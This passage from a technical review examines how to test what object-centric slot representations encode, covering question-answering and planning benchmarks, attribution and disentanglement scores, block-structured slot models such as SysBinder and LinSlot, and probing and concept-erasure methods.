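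One study compared eight slot models, each with seven slots per image, with DINOv2's 196 patch vectors and with a blind version that received random noise instead of an image. With Phi-2, the blind version scored 38.2% on GQA, the slot models 49.7% to 53.9%, and DINOv2 57.8%. On yes/no questions about hypothetical changes to a scene, however, the blind version scored 71.4%, higher than every slot model and DINOv2, apparently because the wording of the questions gave clues to the answers.

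The paper divides GQA's questions into four types. Its own model, mFRESA, learns to reconstruct edges and DINOv2 features as well as the image.

| Slot model | Attribute | Category | Existence | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOSAUR with DINOv2 | 57.6% | 45.3% | 78.0% | 47.0% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 56.8% | 43.2% | 80.0% | 45.5% |
| SPOT | 57.2% | 42.5% | 75.1% | 43.2% |
| SlotDiffusion | 57.4% | 39.8% | 73.5% | 41.3% |
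| Stable-LSD | 56.7% | 43.4% | 75.2% | 44.2% |
| mFRESA | 59.1% | 46.7% | 77.6% | 47.2% |

Singh and colleagues present this as a way to find out which properties a slot encodes, but it's coarse. "Attribute" covers both position and properties such as colour, and the scores for it differ by only 2.4 points across models. The higher accuracy on existence than on category doesn't show that slots encode existence better, because a yes/no question is easier to guess. Blind scores for each type would show how much the slots contribute, but the paper doesn't give them.

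### Finding the slots behind an answer

A system can answer correctly while relying on the wrong slot. To detect this, Singh and colleagues propose attribution-aware grounded accuracy, or AwGA. They use 10,000 GQA questions for which they know the masks of the objects that the answer depends on. For each question, they estimate how strongly each slot influenced the answer and select the $K$ most influential slots, where $K$ is the number of relevant objects. The score is

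$$\mathrm{AwGA} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb 1(\hat y_i = y_i)\;\mathrm{mIoU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(\mathcal A_i),\, \mathcal G_i\bigr)$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the overlap between the selected slots' combined mask and the true mask $\mathcal G_i$, which is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For example, a model might correctly answer a question about a dog. If the most influential slot covers the dog with an overlap of 0.6, the question contributes 0.6. If that slot covers only grass, the question contributes 0.

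With Phi-2, accuracy ranged from 60% to 68% across the eight slot models, while AwGA ranged only from 11% to 14%. Dividing AwGA by accuracy gives an average overlap of 18% to 22% for correct answers. Imprecise masks explain part of this low overlap. An older score, grounded accuracy, which uses the overlap of the predicted masks regardless of which slots influenced the answer, ranged from 31% to 39%. Dividing it by accuracy gives an overlap of 49% to 60% for correct answers, so selecting the influential slots reduces the overlap by more than half.

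One explanation is that the language model often relied on slots that don't cover the relevant object. The object's information might be fragmented or have leaked into other slots. But an inaccurate method for finding influential slots could produce the same result.

That method uses gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a slot changes very slightly. A slot can be essential and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose a system's confidence in "red" is

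$$y = \min(1, s_1) + 0.1\,s_2$$

with $s_1 = 3$ and $s_2 = 1$. A small change in $s_1$ has no effect, because the first term has already reached its maximum, so the gradient method selects $s_2$. Yet setting $s_1$ to zero would reduce $y$ from 1.1 to 0.1.

Integrated gradients, an alternative method, avoid this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. When Singh and colleagues tried them on six models, the scores fell further, to between 7.6% and 9.5%. The two methods ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, which supports using AwGA to compare models. But the choice of method changed the scores by about a third, so an AwGA of 12% doesn't mean the system used the right slot for only 12% of questions.

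A random baseline would also help. Suppose one of seven slots covers the relevant object with an overlap of 0.55 and the others don't touch it. Choosing a slot at random would give an average overlap of about 8%, and the observed 20% would mean selecting the right slot about 36% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because many real questions involve several objects.

A more direct test would replace the dog's slot with one from another image and check whether the answer changes, then do the same with the grass's slot. This needs no gradients, but the language model's answer could also change because the combination of slots is unfamiliar.

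### How much mask quality matters

Singh and colleagues also argue that mask scores poorly predict how useful slots are. Their clearest evidence is a comparison of four models, in which mask overlap and accuracy on VQA-v2 have a rank correlation of −0.2. The correlation is negative only because of FT-DINOSAUR, which has the best masks and the worst accuracy. The other three models rank in the same order on both measures. FT-DINOSAUR is also the only model with a fine-tuned encoder, and Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made its features less general.

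Across all eight models, on the questions used for AwGA, the paper reports correlations of 0.35 with Phi-2 and 0.50 with Qwen2, but the rank correlations calculated from the scores in its table are −0.26 and −0.29. Eight models are too few to establish a weak correlation or rule out a moderate one.

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* reaches a different conclusion by varying one model instead of comparing several. It takes slots from SlotContrast, a slot model for video, at different stages of training and uses each set for planning in Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. The planning success rate correlated with two measures of mask quality, ARI (0.96) and mean best overlap (0.94), though the gains levelled off once the masks were good. But the later slots probably also encode position and angle better, so the correlation doesn't show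 that better masks caused the gains.

### The same slots, different scores

Recent planners resemble that of Janner and colleagues, except that the model finds the slots without being given object outlines. In *Slot-MPC*, Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) train a network to predict how slots change under a robot's actions. They encode a picture of the goal into slots, match these to the predicted slots by distance because slot order can vary, and adjust the actions to minimise the squared distance between the matched slots.

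Such a planner can fail even if the slots encode everything it needs. Suppose each slot stores an object's position and colour, with red as 0 and blue as 1. The red block is at position 0 and the blue block at 4, and the goal is to swap them:

| | Red block | Blue block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current slot | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Goal slot | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |

Matching each block with its own goal has a cost of 16 + 16 = 32. Matching each block with the goal slot at its current position has a cost of only 1 + 1 = 2, so the algorithm picks the second matching. Moving either block slightly would then increase the cost, so a planner that improves its actions in small steps leaves both blocks where they are, even though a probe would read both properties perfectly from these slots.

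Task performance also depends on the network that predicts future slots. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used frozen slots from VideoSAUR and changed only the predictor. On Push-T, the success rate was 61% with a predictor that works forward one step at a time and 76% with one that predicts future slots jointly. It reached 89% when training also hid some objects' histories, so that the predictor had to infer them from the other objects. On questions about what would have happened in a video under different circumstances, hiding objects during training raised accuracy from 48% to 69%. The slot encoder was the same throughout, so its slots could support better performance than the 61% and 48% results showed.

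The highest scores may also overstate what the slots contain, because the predictor received readings of the agent's own position or movement as well. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* separates these influences on Push-T:

| Slots | Agent's own readings | Objects hidden during training | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoSAUR | No | 0 | 74.7% |
| VideoSAUR | No | 1 | 52.0% |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 0 | 73.3% |
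| VideoSAUR | Yes | 1 | 85.3% |
| SlotContrast | No | 0 | 84.7% |
| SlotContrast | Yes | 0 | 85.3% |

Hiding objects improved planning with VideoSAUR's slots only when the agent's sensor readings were also available, so those readings must account for some of the 85.3%. SlotContrast's slots did almost as well without the readings, so their 84.7% is better evidence of what the slots contain.

Low prediction error also doesn't show whether a model uses the right slot. Resani and Shi tested this in an artificial system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, where they knew which object each action affected. When they required the predictor to select a single variable through which the action would enter, it selected an irrelevant one in every test case. Training it to predict the action's effect didn't help, because later layers could pass the effect to the right variables. With an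 added loss based on which object responded first, it selected the correct object in 99.95% of cases. The model with the lowest prediction error did not select a single variable. Because the variables were given rather than learned, these results apply only to the predictor.

### Robot arms and the precision of position

A robot's failures can reveal more about what its slots encode than its success rate can. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube and move it to a target, using frozen slots from SPOT. The arm succeeded in 55.0% of trials with these slots and in 32.6% with DINO's summary vector for each camera image.

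Both versions also received the arm's joint positions and the target's true location, projected onto the camera images. Without the target's location, the success rate with slots fell to 31.0%. The target was visible, and in clear scenes one slot covered it, so the slots evidently didn't supply its position precisely enough for the controller to use.

Li and colleagues sorted the failures automatically, counting a trial as a near miss if the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the target but failed to place the cube there. Near misses made up 31% of trials without the target's location, 21% with its projected location and 2.5% with its exact three-dimensional coordinates. Failures to grasp the cube at all did not decrease. This suggests that imprecise information about the target caused many of the near misses, and that the grasping failures had a different cause.

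Low image resolution caused some of the failures. At 128 by 128 pixels, the cube and a nearby target could fall into the same cell of the image, and no slot model could then have told them apart. Rendering at 224 by 224 raised the success rate from 58.7% to 68.7%.

*STORM* (2026) adds to each slot a code computed from its mask, and reports that this improves robot manipulation. This suggests that slots locate objects less precisely than their masks do, although the gain might instead come from information about the object's outline. *STORM* uses nouns from written instructions to guide its slots, so it does not count as learning without semantic labels.

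### Designing a task around one property

Push-T is unusual because its score includes orientation. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, a trial succeeds only if the position error is below 20 pixels and the block's angle is within 20 degrees of the goal. The angle is well defined because a T has no rotational symmetry. The planner receives the goal only as slots, and it succeeded in 84.7% of trials, compared with 2% for random actions. This is some of the best task-based evidence that slots encode orientation.

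The evidence would be stronger if the angle were scored separately. In trials where the goal angle is close to the starting angle, a planner could pass by getting the position right and hardly turning the block. Goals with the block in the same position but turned by 90 degrees would rule this out.

The same idea works for other properties, such as colour. Researchers can use pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a cube is red or blue, and ask the system whether the cube in each scene is red. If the slots contain nothing about the difference, the system can't do better than 50% on average, however large it is. A score of 90% on new pairs would therefore show that the slots encode the difference, provided the system has no other access to the image. It would not show that colour has its own coordinate, or which slot contains it. A score of 50% would be harder to interpret, because the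 system might have failed to use information that the slots contain.

NaturalBench, one of the benchmarks that Singh and colleagues use, pairs images and questions so that the right answer changes with the image. With Phi-2, the blind version scored 0.4%, the slot models 1.9% to 4.2%, and DINOv2 8.4%. NaturalBench questions combine recognition, attributes and relations, so these scores can't be attributed to a single property. CLEVR's question generator could produce pairs that test colour, size, shape, material and relative position one at a time, but orientation would need a new type of question.

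## Slots built to keep attributes apart

A task score can show that slots encode colour, but not whether colour has its own coordinates. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores that help answer this. Most papers that try to give slots internal structure report these scores.

The scores start from predictors trained with labels, one for each property. Each predictor must also provide a number $R_{ij}$ for how heavily it relies on coordinate $i$ to predict property $j$. For a linear predictor with standardised inputs, this is the absolute size of the weight. For decision trees, it depends on how often the trees split on that coordinate. Here is an invented example with three coordinates and two properties:

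| Coordinate | Colour | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s_1$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $s_3$ | 0 | 0.8 |

Disentanglement measures whether each coordinate serves only one property. Divide each row by its sum to get shares $P_{ij}$, and compute their entropy with the number of properties, $K$, as the base of the logarithm:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

Coordinates $s_1$ and $s_3$ score 1 because each matters for only one property, and $s_2$ scores 0 because it matters equally for both. The overall score weights each coordinate by its share of the total importance in the matrix, so a coordinate that predicts nothing has no weight. The shares here are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the slot scores 0.8.

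Completeness measures whether each property relies on only one coordinate. The calculation is the same, but it runs down the columns, and the base is the number of coordinates, $d$:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_i \tilde P_{ij}\log_d \tilde P_{ij}$$

where $\tilde P_{ij}$ is coordinate $i$'s share of column $j$. The colour column (0.8, 0.2, 0) scores 0.54, and so does the position column.

Informativeness is how well the predictors perform. Eastwood and Williams report it as an error, so lower is better, whereas the slot papers below report accuracy.

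### What a rotation does to the scores

Suppose the slot in the earlier example, which stores colour plus position in $s_1$ and colour minus position in $s_2$, leaves $s_3$ unused. Linear predictors recover both properties without error, so informativeness is perfect. If the two properties are independent and have the same variance, all four weights have the same absolute size, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ each matter equally for colour and position, and disentanglement is 0. Storing colour in $s_1$ and position in $s_2$ would raise disentanglement to 1 without adding information. Eastwood and Williams note that when the data determine the hidden properties only up to a rotation, informativeness remains a valid measure but the other two scores do not.

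Completeness is 0.37 for this rotated slot, but it would be 0.83 if the slot had 64 coordinates, 62 of them unused. The scores also depend on the predictor. On images of a teapot, one VAE's disentanglement was 0.67 with linear predictors and 0.86 with random forests. Scores from papers that use different predictors or slot sizes are therefore hard to compare. *DCI-ES* (2022) adds a score for explicitness, which measures how powerful a predictor has to be to use the representation.

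Orientation can't reach full completeness if the slot stores it smoothly, because a full circle of angles needs at least two coordinates. In a code of ten numbers, an angle stored perfectly as a cosine and a sine would score 0.70 for completeness. Even the most complete model that Eastwood and Williams tested used three coordinates for the teapot's rotation about its vertical axis.

### Ordinary Slot Attention

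Spies and colleagues computed the scores for Slot Attention on two simple datasets, using the strictly filtered slots described earlier and gradient-boosted trees as predictors. One, Sort-of-CLEVR, contains flat circles and squares. The other, based on a set of puzzles called the Relations Game, contains small figures made of blocks, in three sizes. The larger of their two models keeps its image features at full resolution.

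| Model | Dataset | Completeness | Disentanglement | Horizontal position | Shape | Colour | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Relations Game | 0.33 | 0.55 | 77% | – | – | 51% |
| Small | Sort-of-CLEVR | 0.40 | 0.62 | 93% | 90% | 92% | – |
| Large | Relations Game | 0.43 | 0.62 | 84% | – | – | 69% |
| Large | Sort-of-CLEVR | 0.49 | 0.82 | 95% | 96% | 91% | – |

On Sort-of-CLEVR, the large model's slots are informative but only partly sorted by property. The paper cites Eastwood and Williams for its definitions of completeness and disentanglement but reverses the two, so it is unclear which structure score is which. Either way, one of the scores is below 0.5 for every model.

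Spies and colleagues attribute most of the difference in disentanglement between the two models to errors in matching slots to objects. For the small model, they also plotted the coordinates that best encode position against the true positions and found a roughly linear relationship "up to a rotation". The disentanglement scores count horizontal and vertical position as separate properties, so such a rotation lowers the scores even if position is perfectly separate from colour and shape.

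### SysBinder: a slot made of blocks

*Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) changes Slot Attention so that each slot consists of separate blocks. Its model, SysBinder, uses 8 blocks of 256 numbers per slot on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Tex, and 16 blocks of 128 on CLEVR-Hard. As in Slot Attention, the slots compete for image features, and each slot receives a weighted average of those features. SysBinder then splits this average into one piece per block, and a separate small recurrent network updates each block from its piece.

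Each block $b$ also has a memory of 64 learned vectors, called prototypes, which form the rows of a matrix $C_b$. After every update, a mixture of these prototypes replaces the block's contents $s_b$:

$$s_b \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s_b\, C_b^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_b}}\right) C_b$$

where $d_b$ is the size of the block. This limits what the block can hold. Eight colours and three shapes need 11 prototypes if they have separate blocks, but 24 if one block has to store every combination. That may be why blocks tend to specialise, although the limit is soft, because a block can mix prototypes and so represent more than 64 things.

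The split into blocks is built in, as are the memories. Training determines which property goes into which block, without using labels. To find out what a block encodes, Singh, Kim and Ahn clustered its contents over many images and looked at the objects in each cluster. On CLEVR-Easy they found one block whose clusters grouped objects by shape, another by colour and another by position. People have to identify the blocks again for each trained model, because the design doesn't tie colour to a particular block.

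To adapt the scores to blocks, Singh, Kim and Ahn match slots to objects by mask, train gradient-boosted trees, and add up the importance of the coordinates within each block. On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, SysBinder scored nearly twice as high as IODINE, Slot Attention and SLATE on disentanglement and completeness. But the other three models were scored with each coordinate as a separate unit. If a property's importance is spread equally over 8 of 64 coordinates, its completeness is 0.5, but it would be 1 if those 8 coordinates counted as one block. The choice of unit may therefore explain part of the gap in completeness, though not the gap in disentanglement, because adding up importance within blocks can only lower the disentanglement score or leave it unchanged.

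Removing the prototype memories left informativeness and mask quality unchanged but clearly reduced disentanglement and completeness. So the memories organise information that the slots hold even without them.

The decoder also matters. SysBinder gives all the blocks to a Transformer, after a small network has let the blocks within each slot exchange information. Replacing this with Slot Attention's original decoder, which draws each slot separately, caused a large drop in both structure scores. This is a little awkward for the theory, because the theorems about additive decoders rely on drawing slots separately to keep objects apart, yet here the decoder that mixes all the slots keeps attributes apart better.

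Singh, Kim and Ahn also swapped blocks between two objects in a scene and decoded the result. The chosen property swapped between the objects and the others mostly stayed the same, even on textured objects. They show this in pictures but don't score it. SysBinder needs a slot of 2,048 numbers per object instead of 64, and its decoder takes more compute. It was tested on only three variants of CLEVR, none of which varies orientation as a labelled property, so the results don't show whether a block would specialise in orientation.

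### Neural Concept Binder: codes that people can edit

Even if a block encodes only colour, it is still a vector of 128 or 256 numbers. In *Neural Concept Binder*, Stammer, Wüst and colleagues (2024) turn each block into a single code. They train SysBinder, collect each block's contents over many images, and cluster them with an algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. They store a few typical vectors from each cluster. For a new object, the model finds the stored vector closest to each block and outputs that vector's cluster number, so a slot of 2,048 numbers becomes a list of 8 or 16 codes.

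A user can then look up examples of a code, compare two codes, or swap one for another and decode the result. They can also merge two codes that both mean purple, delete a useless code or add a new one. Editing the stored list changes the model's output without retraining.

To measure what the codes retain, Stammer and colleagues trained decision trees to predict shape, colour, size and material. They varied the number of labelled examples and averaged the accuracy over the four properties and three training runs. The results for CLEVR are:

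| Labelled examples | SysBinder's continuous blocks | SysBinder, one prototype per block | Neural Concept Binder's codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 98.9% | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| 200 | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.8% |
| 50 | 93.3% | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| 20 | 79.1% | 49.8% | 88.6% |

With plenty of labels, the codes lose less than two percentage points. With 20 labels, they do better than the continuous blocks, presumably because a tree needs fewer examples to learn from a short list of codes. Reducing each block to its single closest SysBinder prototype works badly, as expected if blocks normally mix several prototypes.

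The codes represent position much less well. A continuous property has no natural clusters, and some blocks that encoded position produced very many codes. In one run, Stammer and colleagues regrouped such a block's codes into "left" and "right", and a classifier could then distinguish the two. Recovering position more precisely requires the continuous block.

A person still has to work out what the codes mean, and the meanings are not always clear. Stammer and colleagues trained a classifier on the codes to recognise a class of large grey cubes, then listed the five codes it relied on. Three meant grey, one covered both red and grey objects, and one meant large. The human reading was "a large gray object", which leaves out the cube shape. Grey is therefore spread over several blocks, which would lower the completeness score, and the code shared by red and grey objects has no single name.

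The most demanding test was a set of Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replaced the digits, so that a "yellow sphere" might stand for one digit. The solver learns each digit from up to ten example pictures, then must identify all 51 pictures in the grid correctly. If errors are independent, a solver that identifies each picture correctly 98% of the time will complete only 36% of the puzzles. On CLEVR objects with ten examples per digit, the solver completed 38% of the puzzles with Neural Concept Binder's codes, none with SysBinder's single prototypes, and 78% with Slot Attention trained on property labels. The 38% is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

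Revising the codes raised the average share of solved puzzles to 49%. Stammer and colleagues call this human revision, but they simulated the human with a decision tree trained on the true properties, and deleted the codes the tree did not use. The result shows that removing poor codes helps, but not that people could identify those codes by looking. When GPT-4 chose the revisions from example images, the share fell to 28%.

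The clustering and the Sudoku grids both used images with one object each. In a separate test on scenes with several objects, a classifier using the codes did about as well as one using Slot Attention trained on labels, and both scored above 95%. All the images came from variants of CLEVR.

### LinSlot: blocks inferred from finished slots

SysBinder has to find objects and attributes at the same time. LinSlot, the model that Gandhi and colleagues built after measuring difference directions in ordinary slots, separates the two jobs. It first trains a slot model in the usual way, then adds a module that infers blocks $c_1, \dots, c_M$ from each finished slot. The blocks must add up to the slot:

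$$\hat s = \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(c_j) + b$$

where each $f_j$ is a learned function and $b$ a constant vector. A penalty on the distance between $s$ and $\hat s$ keeps the sum close to the original slot.

To infer the blocks, the module projects the slot onto 192 learned directions. The blocks compete for these projections through a softmax, much as slots compete for image features. Each block then collects its share of the projections and, as in SysBinder, becomes a mixture of 64 learned prototypes. The additive form and the number of blocks are built in, but the module learns which directions belong together. People name the blocks afterwards.

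Gandhi and colleagues report exact scores for several versions of LinSlot:

| Version | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | ARI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Slots and blocks trained together from the start | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Also without decoding the original slots | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Standard, without recurrent units and small networks in the block module | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

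Nearly every block encodes one property, but a property often takes up more than one block. A property split evenly over two blocks would have a completeness of 0.67 if there were 8 blocks in total and 0.75 if there were 16. Informativeness barely changes across the table's rows while disentanglement varies by more than 0.2, so the training schedule mainly affects how the information is arranged.

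Compared with SysBinder and the ordinary slot models, LinSlot had the best disentanglement and completeness on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard and roughly tied for the best on CLEVR-Tex. But its informativeness was below the best model's on CLEVR-Hard and CLEVR-Tex. A variant that passes the blocks directly to the decoder recovered the lost informativeness, perhaps because it doesn't have to compress the blocks back into a single slot.

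Gandhi and colleagues also swapped blocks between two objects in the same image, using the best training run of each model. LinSlot, its variant and SysBinder all swapped properties correctly on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Tex. On CLEVR-Hard, SysBinder had trouble swapping size. These judgements come from a selection of pictures, so they are weaker evidence than the scores.

### What LinSlot's theorem requires

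Nothing in the reconstruction loss makes such blocks unique, as the impossibility result would lead one to expect. Gandhi and colleagues prove that further assumptions can make them so:

- Each slot is the sum above plus Gaussian noise, and every $f_j$ is piecewise affine.
- The blocks are independent, and block $j$ follows a mixture of $K_j$ Gaussians, for example one for each colour.
- The blocks together contain no more numbers than the slot.
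- No $K_j$ equals the product of two other blocks' values.

The last condition prevents one block from encoding parts of two attributes. Combining shape, which has three values, with material, which has two, would produce a mixture with six components. This combination can't be mistaken for colour if colour has eight components, but counting components would not rule it out if colour had six. The condition also excludes three blocks with a single Gaussian each, since $1 = 1 \times 1$. A rotation across such blocks could be undetectable from the data.

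According to the theorem, the blocks are then determined up to their order and a shift. That seems too strong for blocks of more than one number. If the numbers inside the colour block were rotated and $f_j$ undid the rotation, the slots would stay the same and the block would still follow a mixture of Gaussians. The argument therefore supports at most separation between blocks and does not determine the axes inside each block. It also takes the slots as fixed, so it does not guarantee that they correspond to objects.

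The trained model doesn't meet the theorem's size condition. It infers 8 or 16 blocks of 192 numbers each from a slot of 192 numbers, whereas the theorem would allow 8 blocks of 24. Gandhi and colleagues take LinSlot's consistency across training runs as a sign that their analysis works, but this is weak support when the model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The independence assumption is also easier to satisfy in CLEVR than in photographs, where colour often depends on the kind of object.

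### Using a few labels to fix the names

*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* argues that it is better to name the properties in advance than to inspect clusters afterwards. Its model reserves separate parts of each slot for colour, shape, size, material, coordinates and whether an object is present. A small share of the training images has labels, and a loss on those images trains each part to predict its own property.

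The earlier results for 1% and 15% of the labels show that this works unevenly. Even with labels for every image, colour reached only 91% and shape 93%. The model also learns coordinates from labels, and their average error fell from 0.26 with 1% of the labels to 0.04 with all of them, so these results are not evidence that position emerges without labels. Whether a few labels are enough depends on the use. A program that learns logical rules from the predictions could learn "contains a yellow sphere" with 1% of the labels, but it needed 75% for "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube".

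Labels of this kind make colour readable from the colour part, but the shape part can also encode colour, because the decoder receives the whole slot and the reconstruction loss doesn't depend on which part holds the information. The disentanglement score would test for this, but the paper relies mainly on prediction accuracy and two-dimensional plots of the slots.

Attaching labels after training may require fewer labelled examples. With 20 labelled examples, Neural Concept Binder's codes gave an average accuracy of 89% for shape, colour, size and material. The weakly supervised model averaged 66% for the same properties with 700 labelled images. The comparison is rough because the weakly supervised model's scenes contain up to ten objects, while Neural Concept Binder was tested on one object at a time.

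For everyday photographs, researchers have mostly used other methods. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) notes that earlier object-based models with readable concepts had worked only on synthetic images. Its system uses a pretrained detector to crop out objects and a pretrained network to assign concepts to each crop. It works on COCO but has no slots, and some of its detectors were trained on category labels.

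### Pose variables by design

Unlike colour, position and size affect an image in ways a designer can write down. Some older models, such as SPACE, have a decoder that draws a small picture of each object and pastes it into the scene at a location and size set by reserved numbers. The number that moves the picture sideways is the horizontal position, whatever happens in training, though the encoder still has to learn the right value. Singh, Kim and Ahn point out that this approach doesn't extend to properties such as colour or material.

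Invariant Slot Attention, the 2023 model by Biza and colleagues, calculates the pose from the attention weights instead. If $g_i$ is the location of feature $i$ and $W_{ij}$ its weight for slot $j$, the slot's position and scale along each axis are

$$p_j = \sum_i W_{ij}\, g_i, \qquad \sigma_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}\,(g_i - p_j)^2}$$

The model then computes each feature's location relative to the slot, as $(g_i - p_j)/\sigma_j$. Suppose a slot attends equally to three cells at horizontal positions 2, 3 and 4. Its position is 3, its scale is 0.82, and the relative locations are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the object moves five cells to the right, the slot's position becomes 8 and the relative locations stay the same. Storing position in the slot vector is therefore less useful, although features from a pretrained encoder can still add position information to it.

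$p_j$ can be read without a probe, but its meaning comes from the formula. The formula would produce a position even for an untrained network, whose attention weights also have a centre. The model learns where to attend, so the accuracy of $p_j$ depends on the masks. If another object hides the cell at 4, the position changes from 3 to 2.5 and the scale from 0.82 to 0.5, although the object has neither moved nor shrunk. A probe on an ordinary slot might do better here if the slot encodes the whole object.

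SysBinder's position block and the roughly linear position code in Slot Attention are discoveries in a stronger sense. Both models received position codes with their image features, but neither reserved part of the slot for an object's location. The slots came to encode location through training, and researchers had to search for where it was encoded.

*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* applies slots with built-in pose variables to real video. It uses Invariant Slot Attention to separate an object's identity from its pose across frames, then feeds the result to a diffusion decoder. Its editing examples remove, replace or add whole objects, so they don't test the pose variables.

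A formula of this kind can give an object's orientation only up to a half turn, because it uses the longest direction of the mask, which doesn't distinguish one end from the other. An upright heart and an upside-down one, for example, have the same longest direction. If the decoder draws both correctly, the slot vector must encode which way up the heart is, in whatever form training produced.

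## Combining the tests when they disagree

Even if a slot encodes a heart's orientation, a planner or question-answering network that receives the slot might not use that information. A probe can't show whether the network uses it, because the probe is a separate predictor with its own training.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues directly tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words, uses a given property. They erased the property from BERT's internal vectors and measured how much its predictions suffered. To erase the property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier barely did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The erasure procedure comes from *Null It Out* (2020), which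 used it to hide protected attributes. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly when the words were visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
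| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could identify which words start a phrase, but erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasure lowered BERT's accuracy. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret, because removing a random 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors lowered accuracy nearly as much as erasing grammatical role did.

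Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raise a deeper objection. They prove that a probe can rely on unrelated features even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. Erasing what the probe relies on then damages those other features too. Here is an example with slots of two coordinates and four equally common kinds of object:

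| Object | Colour coordinate | Size coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large blue | 1 | 1 |
| Small blue | 3 | −1 |
| Small red | −1 | −1 |
| Large red | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the first coordinate gives the colour. But a classifier trained to maximise the gap between blue and red objects gives both coordinates equal weight, because this puts the nearest objects 1.41 from its boundary instead of 1. Removing the classifier's direction changes the four size coordinates to 0, −2, 0 and 2. A network that uses only size can then no longer distinguish a large blue object from a small red one, so its accuracy falls even though it never used colour.

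Class means avoid the problem here. The average blue slot is $(2, 0)$ and the average red slot is $(-2, 0)$, so removing the direction between them leaves size intact. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with this approach. Erasing grammatical role now required removing 41 directions and lowered word accuracy from 94% to 79%, while removing random directions left it at 94%. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical role, but far less than the original drop to 7% suggested. Adding the true labels to the erased vectors raised accuracy to 97%, further evidence that the missing property caused the loss.

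Using means does not fully solve the problem. If most blue objects in the data were large, the blue and red means would also differ in size, so erasing colour would again damage the size information.

### Erasing a property from a slot

No published study appears to have erased a named property from object slots in this way, or edited slots along a probe's weights. The difference directions of Gandhi and colleagues come closest to such edits. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) masks a whole slot in a model that predicts physical outcomes. Masking the target object's slot lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 63.3%, while masking an irrelevant slot lowered it only to 70.9%. The model evidently uses the target's slot, but the test can't show which property it uses. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) compares targeted and random erasure in a visual world model, but it chooses the subspaces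 to erase by principal component analysis, without labels for a named property.

The method should carry over to slots without much change. First match slots to objects and collect the slots of many labelled objects. For a category such as colour, take the differences between class means, which span at most seven directions for eight colours. For orientation, compute the covariance of every slot coordinate with $\cos n\theta$ and with $\sin n\theta$, which gives two directions. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, and let $\mu$ be the mean slot. The erased slot is

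$$s' = s - UU^\top(s-\mu)$$

Mean ablation sets the slot's component in the subspace to its average value. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) explains why zero would be a worse choice. If a coordinate is always near 10, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and setting it to zero would do damage unrelated to the property.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant one if and only if all the class means are equal. For numerical properties and squared error, the condition is zero covariance between the slot vectors and the property. The formula above meets both conditions on the slots used to compute $U$, though LEACE's own formula does so with a smaller change to the vectors. A fresh linear probe on new scenes should confirm that the property can no longer be predicted linearly.

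A network with hidden layers may still recover an erased property. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. A slot decoder could recover a property in the same way, so a lack of effect from erasure is only weak evidence that the decoder ignores the property. *LEACE* conjectures that erasing a property so that no nonlinear predictor can recover it is intractable in general.

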